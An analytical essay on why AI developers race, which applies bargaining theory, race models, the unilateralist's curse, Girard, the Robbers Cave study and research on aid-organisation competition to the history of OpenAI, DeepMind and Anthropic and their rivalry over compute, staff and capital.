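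Fearon objects that the security dilemma alone doesn't explain why the parties fail to reach an agreement. He considers it far-fetched that two states in a pure stag hunt would fail to cooperate if they could talk. Jervis was less optimistic, because talk can reveal suspicion as well as dispel it. Fearon looks instead to private information, commitment problems and, less plausibly in his view, prizes that can't be divided.

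**Private information.** Suppose that A and B have 100 to divide between them. A puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent and won't accept less than 70, while B puts its own at 60 per cent and won't accept less than 50. They can't simply compare what they know, because each would gain by exaggerating its strength. In Fearon's model, a claim that a party can make without giving anything up doesn't change the outcome, because a weak party would make the same claim as a strong one. For example, Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" when Russia warned in July 1914 that it wouldn't tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia.

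Revealing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't explain why its chances were that good without endangering its plan. A developer with a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, since proving its lead might help a rival catch up.

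| What a rival wants to know | What it can observe |
|---|---|
| How good a developer's products are | Nearly everything, by using them |
| How much compute it has | A rough figure, from data centres and announced deals |
| What it uses the compute for | Little |
| How capable its unreleased models are | Little, until it releases them or someone talks |
| How careful it is | What it publishes and what former staff reveal |
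| What it would do with a decisive lead | Nothing directly |

**Commitment problems.** A commitment problem arises when a party can't make a believable promise because it would later gain by breaking it. Suppose B would win 40 per cent of the time if it raced today, but only 10 per cent of the time if it waited a year. With the same prize and costs as before, racing is worth 30 to B today and nothing next year. A would be willing to promise B 35 next year in return for waiting. But by then B could no longer gain by racing, so A could break its promise and give B nothing. B foresees this and races today, so A gets 50 instead of 65.

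Fearon explains preventive wars as attacks by a declining state that fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Both sides may understand each other's motives perfectly, so Kydd's tests wouldn't help. Motives can also change. Jervis points out that leaders committed to peace can't bind their successors, and a company's next chief executive or largest investor might likewise have different goals.

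Paying B in advance fails too, since B could take the money and race anyway. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper about competition between states, proposes that the leader share some of its technology while the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. The follower then remains close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. When winning is very valuable, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. But the arrangement could backfire if the shared technology also made the dangerous research easier.

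Another commitment problem arises when the prize itself is a source of power. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Chips and lead time are similar, since a company that concedes them is weaker in the next negotiation.

**Indivisible prizes.** Some prizes can't be shared, such as a throne or being the first to develop advanced AI. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for conflict because the parties could pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Suppose that A and B are equally matched and that racing is worth 40 to each. Tossing a coin for the right to build advanced AI alone would be worth 50 to each. But the loser of the toss would get nothing by accepting the result and 40 by racing, so it would race.

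Developers could also agree to divide the profits from being first, or to share control over how people use the technology. The winner would then have to keep its promise just when its AI had made it least dependent on the others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations for war to AI competition and gives more weight to commitment problems, such as this one, than to private information.

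### When each developer thinks it is the safest

Suppose two developers care only about safety, but each puts the chance of a safe result at 0.9 if it wins and 0.6 if its rival wins. Each then considers its rival's victory two thirds as good as its own, which gives it the same stake in winning as a selfish developer with an enmity of about 0.33.

The race formula of Armstrong and colleagues, *s* = Δ/*e*, shows what could follow. As an illustration only, suppose each developer believes that the same precautions would be two thirds as effective in its rival's hands. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can then afford a safety level of only about 0.3 before the follower overtakes it. The result depends heavily on how much the developers distrust each other's methods:

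| Chance of safety each gives itself | Chance it gives its rival | Equivalent enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the follower races out of concern for safety, but by its own estimate this makes a safe result less likely. If it had dropped out, the leader could have taken full precautions, and the follower would have put the chance of a safe result at 60 per cent. With the follower still racing, it puts the chance at only 18 per cent (0.6 × 0.3). The leader has more confidence in its own methods than the follower does, but its estimate also falls, from 90 to 27 per cent.

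Developers can sincerely believe that they are the safest. Each sees all of its own precautions but only some of its rivals'. People also tend to join a company whose approach they trust, and some founders started new companies because they distrusted an existing one. The belief is also convenient because it lets ambitious people do what they already wanted.

Still, two reasonable developers should find it hard to keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two rational people who start with the same assumptions can't hold different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. If developers still disagree after a frank exchange, they must have started with different assumptions or be reasoning badly. In practice their exchanges are rarely frank, because evidence about safety often includes trade secrets.

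If the two developers gave their opinions equal weight, both would put each company's chance of a safe result at 0.75. Their stake in winning would disappear even though neither had learned anything new about the technology.

### One optimist is enough

Developers can also take too many risks when they aren't competing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine that each of twenty countries could cool the earth by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic country thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so its decision determines the outcome for all twenty.

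Suppose five labs are considering a dangerous step, such as releasing a model that criminals could misuse. Each lab has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one lab takes the step is therefore 41 per cent, even if all five have good intentions.

Requiring more labs to agree reduces this risk, but a rule that is too strict blocks useful steps. In the next table, each lab is also assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of judging a safe step dangerous.

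| Rule | Labs take a dangerous step | Labs take a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lab may act | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule prevents nearly all of the dangerous steps and has little downside. If all five labs must agree, the most pessimistic lab decides for everyone, just as the most optimistic lab does when each can act alone.

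Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Talking is the simplest way to do this. If steps are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and one lab judges a step safe while four others judge it dangerous, that lab should put the odds of danger at 729 to 1. Labs that can't talk could each demand stronger evidence. To bring the group's risk back to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its own chance of wrongly approving a dangerous step to about 2 per cent.

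The calculations assume that the labs make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and a vote wouldn't help. An assessor that used different methods could help more than a sixth lab with the same test.

### If we don't build it, someone less careful will

A developer that fears advanced AI may still build it, arguing that someone less careful otherwise would. Jervis recounts a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme to build it warned that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead.

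The conclusion that a developer makes the world safer by joining the race follows if four premises are true:

1. Someone else will build advanced AI if this developer doesn't.
2. Whoever does so will be less careful.
3. By taking part, the developer has a real chance of being first or of making others more careful.
4. Its care removes more danger than its participation adds.

Suppose a new developer believes that its only rival has a 0.6 chance of a safe result and that it would have a 0.9 chance itself. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, the overall chance of safety rises to 0.75, before accounting for the extra competition. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if that competition lowers the chance of safety by less than 15 percentage points. In the race illustration with these beliefs, competition lowered it by far more, so staying out would have been better by the newcomer's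 own estimate.

If five such rivals are already racing, a sixth probably adds less pressure, which makes the argument more plausible. But with a one-in-six chance of winning, the newcomer raises the chance of safety by only five percentage points, before subtracting the danger it adds. Its case for joining then depends more on whether it can influence the others.

Every developer can make this argument at once. The first premise is true for each developer because the others keep building, and they may keep building because they accept the same argument. If they all stopped, the premise would be false. Every developer can also sincerely believe the second premise. Several careful developers might be right about a reckless outsider, but they can't all be right that each is more careful than the others.

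The argument is easy to accept if one forgets that everyone could stop. In 1903, a British officer compared what would happen if Britain, Russia, or both built a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, and concluded that Britain should build one. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

A developer that sincerely relies on the argument should therefore be willing to stop if it could verify that everyone else had stopped. If it still refused, it would need another reason for building. The developer would give up little by offering to stop while others kept racing, so the offer wouldn't prove much about its motives until the others accepted.

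Some philosophers would reject the argument even if its premises were true. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams used the case to question the view that only consequences matter, arguing that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. A developer could refuse to build for this reason if its goal is that its own AI never causes a disaster, but it would have to weigh the consequences if its goal is that nobody's AI does.

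The weakest premise in practice may be that the rival is less careful, because each company is comparing itself with its rival. Companies could pool their judgements, or an outside assessor could compare their precautions, and even a rough ranking would show some of them that they were wrong. Jervis notes that inspection can relieve immediate fears and warn of later danger, but can't guarantee that intentions won't change. An assessor could likewise check how a company tests its models today, but not what it would do with a decisive lead. A bad report could also intensify the race, because if an assessor found the leader careless and the leader didn't improve, its rivals would have more reason to overtake it.

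## Imitation, group loyalty and the need to survive as causes of rivalry

The race models assume that a developer wants to win and show what follows from that. Three accounts of how such rivalry arises come from literary criticism, psychology and the study of aid organisations. None is about AI, but each describes rivalry between parties that have a lot in common, such as what they want, where they come from or who pays them.

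### Wanting what a rival wants

René Girard (1923–2015) thought that people learn what to want by copying others. He developed the idea while teaching novels by Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Dostoyevsky and Proust that were new to him, and published it in French in 1961 in the book later translated as *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard* explains how copying can end in violence:

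1. A person takes someone as a model and begins to want what the model wants. Advertisers rely on this when they hire a celebrity to promote a product.
2. If the model is remote, no rivalry follows. Don Quixote becomes a knight in imitation of Amadis, whom he will never meet. Girard calls this external mediation.
3. If the model is close, both reach for the same thing. A doctoral student who imitates a supervisor may end up competing with the supervisor for recognition. Girard calls this internal mediation.
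4. The imitator comes to want to be the model, which is impossible, and resents the model as the main obstacle.
5. When such rivalries threaten a whole community, its members unite against one victim, whom they sincerely blame for the trouble, and peace returns for a while.

Girard added the scapegoat to his theory in *Violence and the Sacred* (1972) and set the theory out most fully in *Things Hidden Since the Foundation of the World* (1978). In an introductory lecture reproduced on the website Wisdom Portal, he says that a conflict needs an object to start, but that the object matters less as the rivalry intensifies.

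In the earlier example of two labs that can be careful or fast, each lab's stake in winning is independent of its rival's. If Girard is right, a rise in one lab's stake should raise the other's. Suppose each lab has a stake of 0.4 of its own and adds to it a fraction *m* of its rival's stake. Both stakes then settle at 0.4/(1 − *m*). These numbers are invented.

| Fraction copied, *m* | Final stake of each lab | What the labs do | Chance of a safe outcome |
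|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Both careful | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One fast, one careful | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | Both fast | 0.6 |

The prize and the danger are the same in every row, so imitation alone causes two labs that would have been careful to race.

Girard's theory also implies that the most similar developers should be the bitterest rivals, and that more chips or a share of the winner's profits wouldn't calm them, because once they are rivals they are more preoccupied with each other than with chips or profits. In the race models, however, sharing the prize does help. Girard's theory would be weakened if hostility faded once compute became plentiful, or if developers were most hostile to competitors quite unlike themselves. Copying alone would be weak evidence for the theory, since a company that buys chips after its rival does may simply have learned that chips are useful.

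Critics object that Girard based his psychology on fiction instead of studying people, and that no evidence could refute his theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a violent myth as evidence of an ancient killing, and a peaceful one as evidence that later storytellers covered the killing up. Anyone applying the theory to companies could make the same mistake. The Raven Foundation's *Mimetic Theory Glossary* describes rivals who insist they are completely different while copying each other's desire for things such as market share. On that reading, two companies confirm the theory whether they look alike or claim to be different. The narrower claim, that a rival's desire for something makes people want it more, is easier to test.

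The technology investor Peter Thiel draws heavily on Girard in a book of business advice, though UnHerd (2025) argues that Silicon Valley has missed Girard's deeper idea, that people copy whole identities as well as desires. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, *A Girardian interpretation of the Altman affair* suggested that Altman was the sacrificial victim. It conceded that nobody could tell whether this reading worked until someone had done the analysis, so the reading remains conjecture. It also fits the events badly, because in Girard's theory expelling the victim should bring peace, but OpenAI's staff revolted and Altman returned within days.

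### Two groups of boys at a summer camp

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a three-week summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for 22 boys aged about eleven and twelve. They chose healthy, well-adjusted boys from similar families in one city who didn't know each other (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*). Differences in background therefore couldn't explain any hostility that followed.

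The boys first lived in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which developed their own leaders and customs. The staff brought the groups together for a tournament with prizes that only one group could win. The boys traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. When Sherif and colleagues asked them to name friends from the whole camp, about 93 per cent of each group's choices were its own members. This is weaker evidence of hostility than it seems, because the boys had lived only with their own group and knew its members better.

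In another test, the boys competed to pick up beans. The staff then projected what each boy had supposedly collected and asked everyone to estimate the number. The picture always showed 35 beans, but the boys tended to overestimate their own group's performance and underestimate the other's. Developers might compare their safety records in the same way, each sincerely believing its own is better even when the evidence is equal.

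The contest also changed relations within the groups. The Eagles' first leader, Craig, walked away from a tug-of-war that his side was losing and later pretended to be asleep during a raid. He dropped to the middle of the group's ranking, and Mason, who threatened to beat up teammates who didn't try harder, replaced him as leader.

The researchers next tried to reconcile the groups. They first simply brought the boys together seven times, including for meals, films and a chance to set off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. Sherif and colleagues report that the boys kept to their own groups and jeered at each other, and that the last meeting, a lunch, turned into a food fight.

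The staff reduced the hostility by giving the boys a series of what Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, calls superordinate goals. These are goals that strongly appeal to both groups but that neither can achieve alone. The staff secretly shut off the camp's water, so the thirsty boys had to solve the problem together. Later the groups pooled their resources to get a film they all wanted, and worked together on the only vehicle that could fetch their food. Hostility returned after the first tasks but faded over the series, and the boys chose more friends from the other group.

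The psychologist Roger Brown called Sherif's experiment the most successful field experiment on conflict between groups, but later research has made it look less natural. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, interviewed participants and staff and found that the staff had inflated scores to keep the contest close. They had also let the Eagles win because they feared that the homesick boys would go home if they lost. Staff in Sherif's camps supplied matches for burning flags and photographed raids instead of stopping them. The psychologist Michael Billig had already pointed out in 1976 that the staff were a third group in the experiments.

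At an earlier camp, in 1953, the boys made friends before the staff divided them. The winners of one game congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, and a counsellor called them "soft" for it. Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Sherif wrote the study off as a failure. Humphreys, reviewing Perry's later book *The Lost Boys*, repeats her finding that Sherif hardly mentioned it in print. Mundell, in another review, repeats her charge that the researchers were confirming a belief instead of investigating it.

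Competing for a prize therefore doesn't reliably make similar people hostile to each other, at least without encouragement from someone who wants a fight. The finding that joint tasks reduce hostility is somewhat better supported, because meetings without a task, also held after the tournament, failed to reduce it. But Sherif had no comparison group that went without the tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway.

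If AI companies resemble the boys' groups, competition would make their staff think worse of rivals' staff and punish their own leaders for seeming half-hearted about winning. The race models include neither effect. Sherif's account also predicts that summits and dinners won't reduce hostility unless the guests have to work together. Good relations between staff at fiercely competing companies would count against the account, as would hostility that persisted after several successful joint tasks. The July 2026 statement signed by more than a thousand employees of rival companies is some evidence of good relations, though the signers were self-selected.

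A shared safety goal isn't necessarily a superordinate goal, one that groups can only reach together, because a developer may believe it can build safe AI alone. Checking that everyone has slowed down is a better candidate, since no company can do that by itself. The signers asked for help with this kind of task, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) labels "Build the brake".

Rivals can also unite against a common enemy. Sherif united rival groups of boys this way in 1949 but decided not to repeat the method because it creates larger conflicts in the long run. The joint warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic about open-weight models, which Axios described in July, could also lead to larger conflicts.

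Relations between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are bad. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw the companies' February dispute over advertising as the start of a "trash talk era". Fortune reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" in a note to staff, and that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had refused to hold hands at a summit. According to an article in To Vima, such relationships are shaping how AI reaches the public. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for the race-like dynamic.

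In Sherif's account, the contest would cause the bad feeling, rather than the other way round. We can't tell from public insults which came first, and the insults may be partly marketing. Applying the Robbers Cave study to these companies is conjecture until someone measures what their employees think of each other and how that changes as competition rises and falls.

### Aid organisations that couldn't afford to object

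Rivals can also behave badly without ill feeling if each must keep winning funding to survive. Cooley and Ron (2002), in *The NGO Scramble*, studied international aid organisations, most of which sincerely want to help people. Governments and United Nations agencies increasingly paid them through short contracts awarded by competitive bidding. In war relief, a contract typically lasted three to six months. An organisation had to hire staff and rent offices before starting work, and recovered these costs only if it won further contracts.

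Cooley and Ron argue that this produces three problems. An organisation that reports a failing project risks losing its renewal, so it keeps quiet. An organisation that protests can expect a competitor to replace it. And when several organisations offer the same service, the recipient can play them off against each other.

The easiest test of the argument was in Kyrgyzstan, where for-profit companies advised the government on economic reform, mostly under one-year contracts. One of them, the Barents Group, helped draft a new tax code. Officials rewrote it and added many exemptions, and tax revenue fell after it took effect in 1996. The US aid agency nevertheless renewed the company's project in 2001 for the eighth year in a row. Among dozens of projects, Cooley and Ron found only one that contractors had ended voluntarily because the recipients weren't cooperating.

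Cooley and Ron's harder test case was a non-profit with a strong ethical reputation, which they call Refugee Help to protect its identity. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, about 200 aid organisations competed for more than $1 billion in contracts in Goma, in what was then Zaire. The refugee camps there sheltered the militias responsible for the genocide, which sold some of the aid and recruited among the refugees.

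Many of Refugee Help's staff saw the problem, but the organisation never debated it internally or wrote a position paper. Its work in Goma funded 13 per cent of its headquarters costs at the peak of the crisis. Refugee Help could have organised a joint threat to stop distributing food, but it couldn't rely on other organisations to join in. During a security crisis in one camp, a competitor signalled that it would take over Refugee Help's contract at once if distribution stopped even temporarily. One staff member thought leaving would have achieved nothing, because the others "would have just carried on without us". AI developers make much the same argument when they say someone less careful would replace them.

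The Red Cross had the legal authority to inspect prisoner-of-war camps in Bosnia. Its inspectors interviewed prisoners in private and kept track of them until their release. United Nations troops and European monitors then began their own inspections, partly to show donors that they were useful. They had little training and didn't register prisoners. Camp commanders preferred these easier visits, and some turned the Red Cross away by claiming that another inspector had already come, even when none had. Outside assessors of AI companies could face the same problem. If several assessors compete for access, a developer can choose the least demanding one, even if they all care about safety.

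Cooley and Ron's mechanism doesn't require a developer to value winning for its own sake. Suppose a lab cares only about safety and puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.8 if it survives and 0.7 if it goes bankrupt. Rushing out its next model would lower that chance by 0.03 but raise the lab's chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Lab's funding | Chance of a good outcome if careful | Chance of a good outcome if it rushes |
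|---|---|---|
| Runs out unless the next model succeeds | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gives a 90 per cent chance of survival either way | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The lab with insecure funding rushes and the secure one doesn't, though they share the same goal and beliefs. In the race models, behavior depends on how much money the developers have. In Cooley and Ron's account, it also depends on how long the money lasts and who can withdraw it. On their account, five years of guaranteed funding should make a developer more willing to slow down or admit a problem, whereas on Girard's theory it would change little.

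If developers with secure funding cut the same corners as those that must keep raising money, that would be evidence against Cooley and Ron's explanation. Google is already a difficult case for them, because it funds its AI laboratory from a very profitable business and is racing anyway. Google might be racing because it fears that AI will destroy that business, but then the threat is losing customers, not the short contracts that Cooley and Ron describe.

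The parallel with Goma is also imperfect because AI researchers have spoken more openly about the danger. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed about the danger and said that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Refugee Help's staff also saw a danger while their organisation carried on, but neither they nor their managers protested much. Well-known AI researchers can easily find other work, which may make it safer for them to speak.

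Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) comes close to Cooley and Ron's argument when it says that the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic are giving way to an arms race for market share. Its examples are Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the companies' deals with the Pentagon. These may show a change in behaviour, but they don't show that insecure funding caused it, so applying Cooley and Ron's argument here is also conjecture.

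Cooley and Ron acknowledge that three cases can't provide a definitive test. Refugee Help's staff also feared violence from the militias, and the organisation might have stayed in Goma even if it had no competitors, because it was helping thousands of people. Heiss and Johnson (2016) argue that an aid organisation's behaviour also depends on internal traits, such as management structure and staff ideology, and on its dealings with others.

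Some organisations resisted the pressure. The Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières stopped bidding for contracts in Goma and campaigned against the militias' presence in the camps instead. Catholic Relief Services has refused government contracts for projects it considered misguided, and was usually able to do so because it could draw on money from Catholic dioceses. Cooley and Ron recommend that donors offer longer contracts and money that organisations can spend as they see fit, so that one organisation's survival no longer depends on another's failure.

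## How OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to compete for compute, staff and capital

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they were worried about unsafe AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because their founders didn't trust the people already building AI. The record of how the three became rivals is unusually detailed because Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder, sued the company in 2024 and many of the founders' emails became court exhibits. The emails help to test whether developers race because they want to win, mistrust each other or need money to survive. But each side chose exhibits that helped its own case, and testimony given ten years later is weaker evidence of what people wanted at the time.

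### From one team to two

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in one team. In the race models, a team with no close rival can be careful without being overtaken, so the plan made sense if other people trusted the team and its owner.

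Elon Musk testified that OpenAI came about essentially because of a conversation with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sam Altman gave a similar reason in an email to Musk in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the argument that if we don't build AI, someone less careful will. Altman didn't mention in the email that a second team might add to the danger.

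OpenAI's founders didn't intend to start a race. In November 2015, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, hoped it would be a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Three months later, Elon Musk told him that they had to hire the best people in the world or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Musk still gave safety as his reason, saying that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", but he was now competing much as he would have if he had wanted to win for its own sake.

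Hassabis felt betrayed by Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used what they heard there "to double-cross him", according to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review*. DeepMind had shared its plans with people it hoped would help, and some of them became competitors. Around 2019, OpenAI proposed a joint venture with DeepMind to work on advanced AI, but Hassabis declined, according to people familiar with the episode.

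### Who would control OpenAI

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and money. Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control it, and the others objected, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

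Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a week later that they were afraid Musk would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their power to leave would protect them. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to building AGI. They faced a commitment problem, since even if Musk was sincere in 2017, nothing could have held him to his promise later. He answered within ten minutes that discussions were over, and he left the board in February 2018.

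In the same email, Altman was told "we don't understand your cost function" and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The four had founded an organisation together to make AI safe, yet they couldn't tell what the others wanted. Companies that know each other mainly through products and press releases should find it harder to judge each other's motives.

Altman testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", but Fortune (2026) notes that he and Musk had both sought to be chief executive. Altman therefore had reasons of both principle and ambition to oppose Musk. He also testified that Musk left because he lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, not over principle, according to Quartz (2026). In December 2018 Musk had indeed put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind at zero without a dramatic change. Musk later founded a competitor, xAI.

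In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the for-profit plans and that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle which of the founders cared most about safety.

### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led much of the work on its language models. According to Karen Hao's history of the company, he argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but delay releasing them so that it had time to make them safe. OpenAI had sought a lead partly for safety, but when it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it encouraged DeepMind to put more resources into large language models.

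By then Amodei was on bad terms with OpenAI's other leaders. An account originally from the Wall Street Journal and carried by To Vima describes several quarrels in which safety, trust and personal standing were hard to separate:

- In 2017, an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and governments. Brockman took from this the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered quitting.
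- In 2018, Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job.
- Amodei was angry that Brockman and Altman hadn't told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and he felt that Altman underplayed his contributions.
- Amodei and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. Altman later accused the two of plotting against him, which they denied.

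When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was directly about safety, although Amodei would also have wanted more power at OpenAI if he believed he would make it safer. In a long memo, he contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen others left within weeks.

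Each new organisation made its founders less dependent on people they distrusted, but it also added a competitor. Hassabis said of DeepMind, "We're only one actor in this now," according to Fortune (2026). He counted five or six other leaders, as well as the Chinese laboratories, and said getting AGI "safely over the line" was much more important than the commercial race.

### Compute

In 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years if OpenAI would promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition. The next year, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a Google laboratory then separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He had also heard that Google Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. The two laboratories were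 apparently competing for computing, but Google owned both and could intervene. It merged them in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no common owner, but they increasingly share suppliers. The companies themselves announced these deals in late 2025:

| Buyer | Supplier | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud computing |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to a million of Google's AI chips |
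| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud computing |

Google earns money from its sale to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so it also gains when Anthropic does well. The sale would be hard to explain if Google mainly wanted to beat Anthropic, since Google DeepMind can't use the chips that Anthropic is using. In the earlier example of two labs, the winner could remove the reason to race by giving the loser 30 per cent of the prize. Owning part of a rival also reduces the reason to race, though Google's share of Anthropic is less than 30 per cent and Google is still racing.

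In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It seems to have signed them because it needed more compute at short notice.

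Long-term contracts ease a shortage of compute, but they can make slowing down more expensive. A developer that has promised to pay for chips must still pay if it stops training new models, unless it can cancel the contract. It may be able to cover the payments by reselling the capacity or with income from its existing models. The aid organisations that Cooley and Ron studied were in a similar position after hiring staff and renting offices.

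Scarce compute also forces choices within a company. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that OpenAI decided to close the mobile app for Sora, its video generator, after employees complained that it drained computing resources. At the same time, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. His announcement is good evidence of what took up his time, but it doesn't show that the safety teams lost money, compute or influence.

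### Staff

OpenAI had to compete for researchers from its first day. On 11 December 2015, hours before the public announcement, Altman emailed Musk that he had heard DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". OpenAI had offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised everyone's pay by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The emails don't show how many offers DeepMind actually made.

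In early 2016, Brockman reported that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. By June 2025, Altman was saying that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior recruits could expect such sums. Both men had something to gain from their versions, because Altman was trying to keep his staff and Bosworth had to reassure colleagues who had been offered much less.

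These offers resemble the bids in Manheim's model of resource contention. They move researchers from one company to another but can't quickly increase the total number of researchers. The researchers receive the money, so it isn't wasted as the coins are in Manheim's model, but a company that pays more for staff has to earn or raise more.

Money isn't the only thing that attracts researchers. According to Altman's email, OpenAI's first recruits said they welcomed DeepMind's offers, since DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. This might reflect Anthropic's reputation for safety, but Anthropic was also smaller and growing fast, so it had many vacancies and fewer engineers to lose.

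John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines a few months later. Moves like his make it hard for rivals to remain strangers or keep their methods entirely secret. Knowing each other hasn't prevented hostility, though, and the most bitter rivalry is between two chief executives who used to work together.

### Capital

Musk gave OpenAI under $45 million while it was purely a non-profit, and other donors gave over $90 million, according to a company blog post described by Fortune (2024). Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, estimated that DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting compute. That sum was little more than 1 per cent of the annual profit of Google's parent company.

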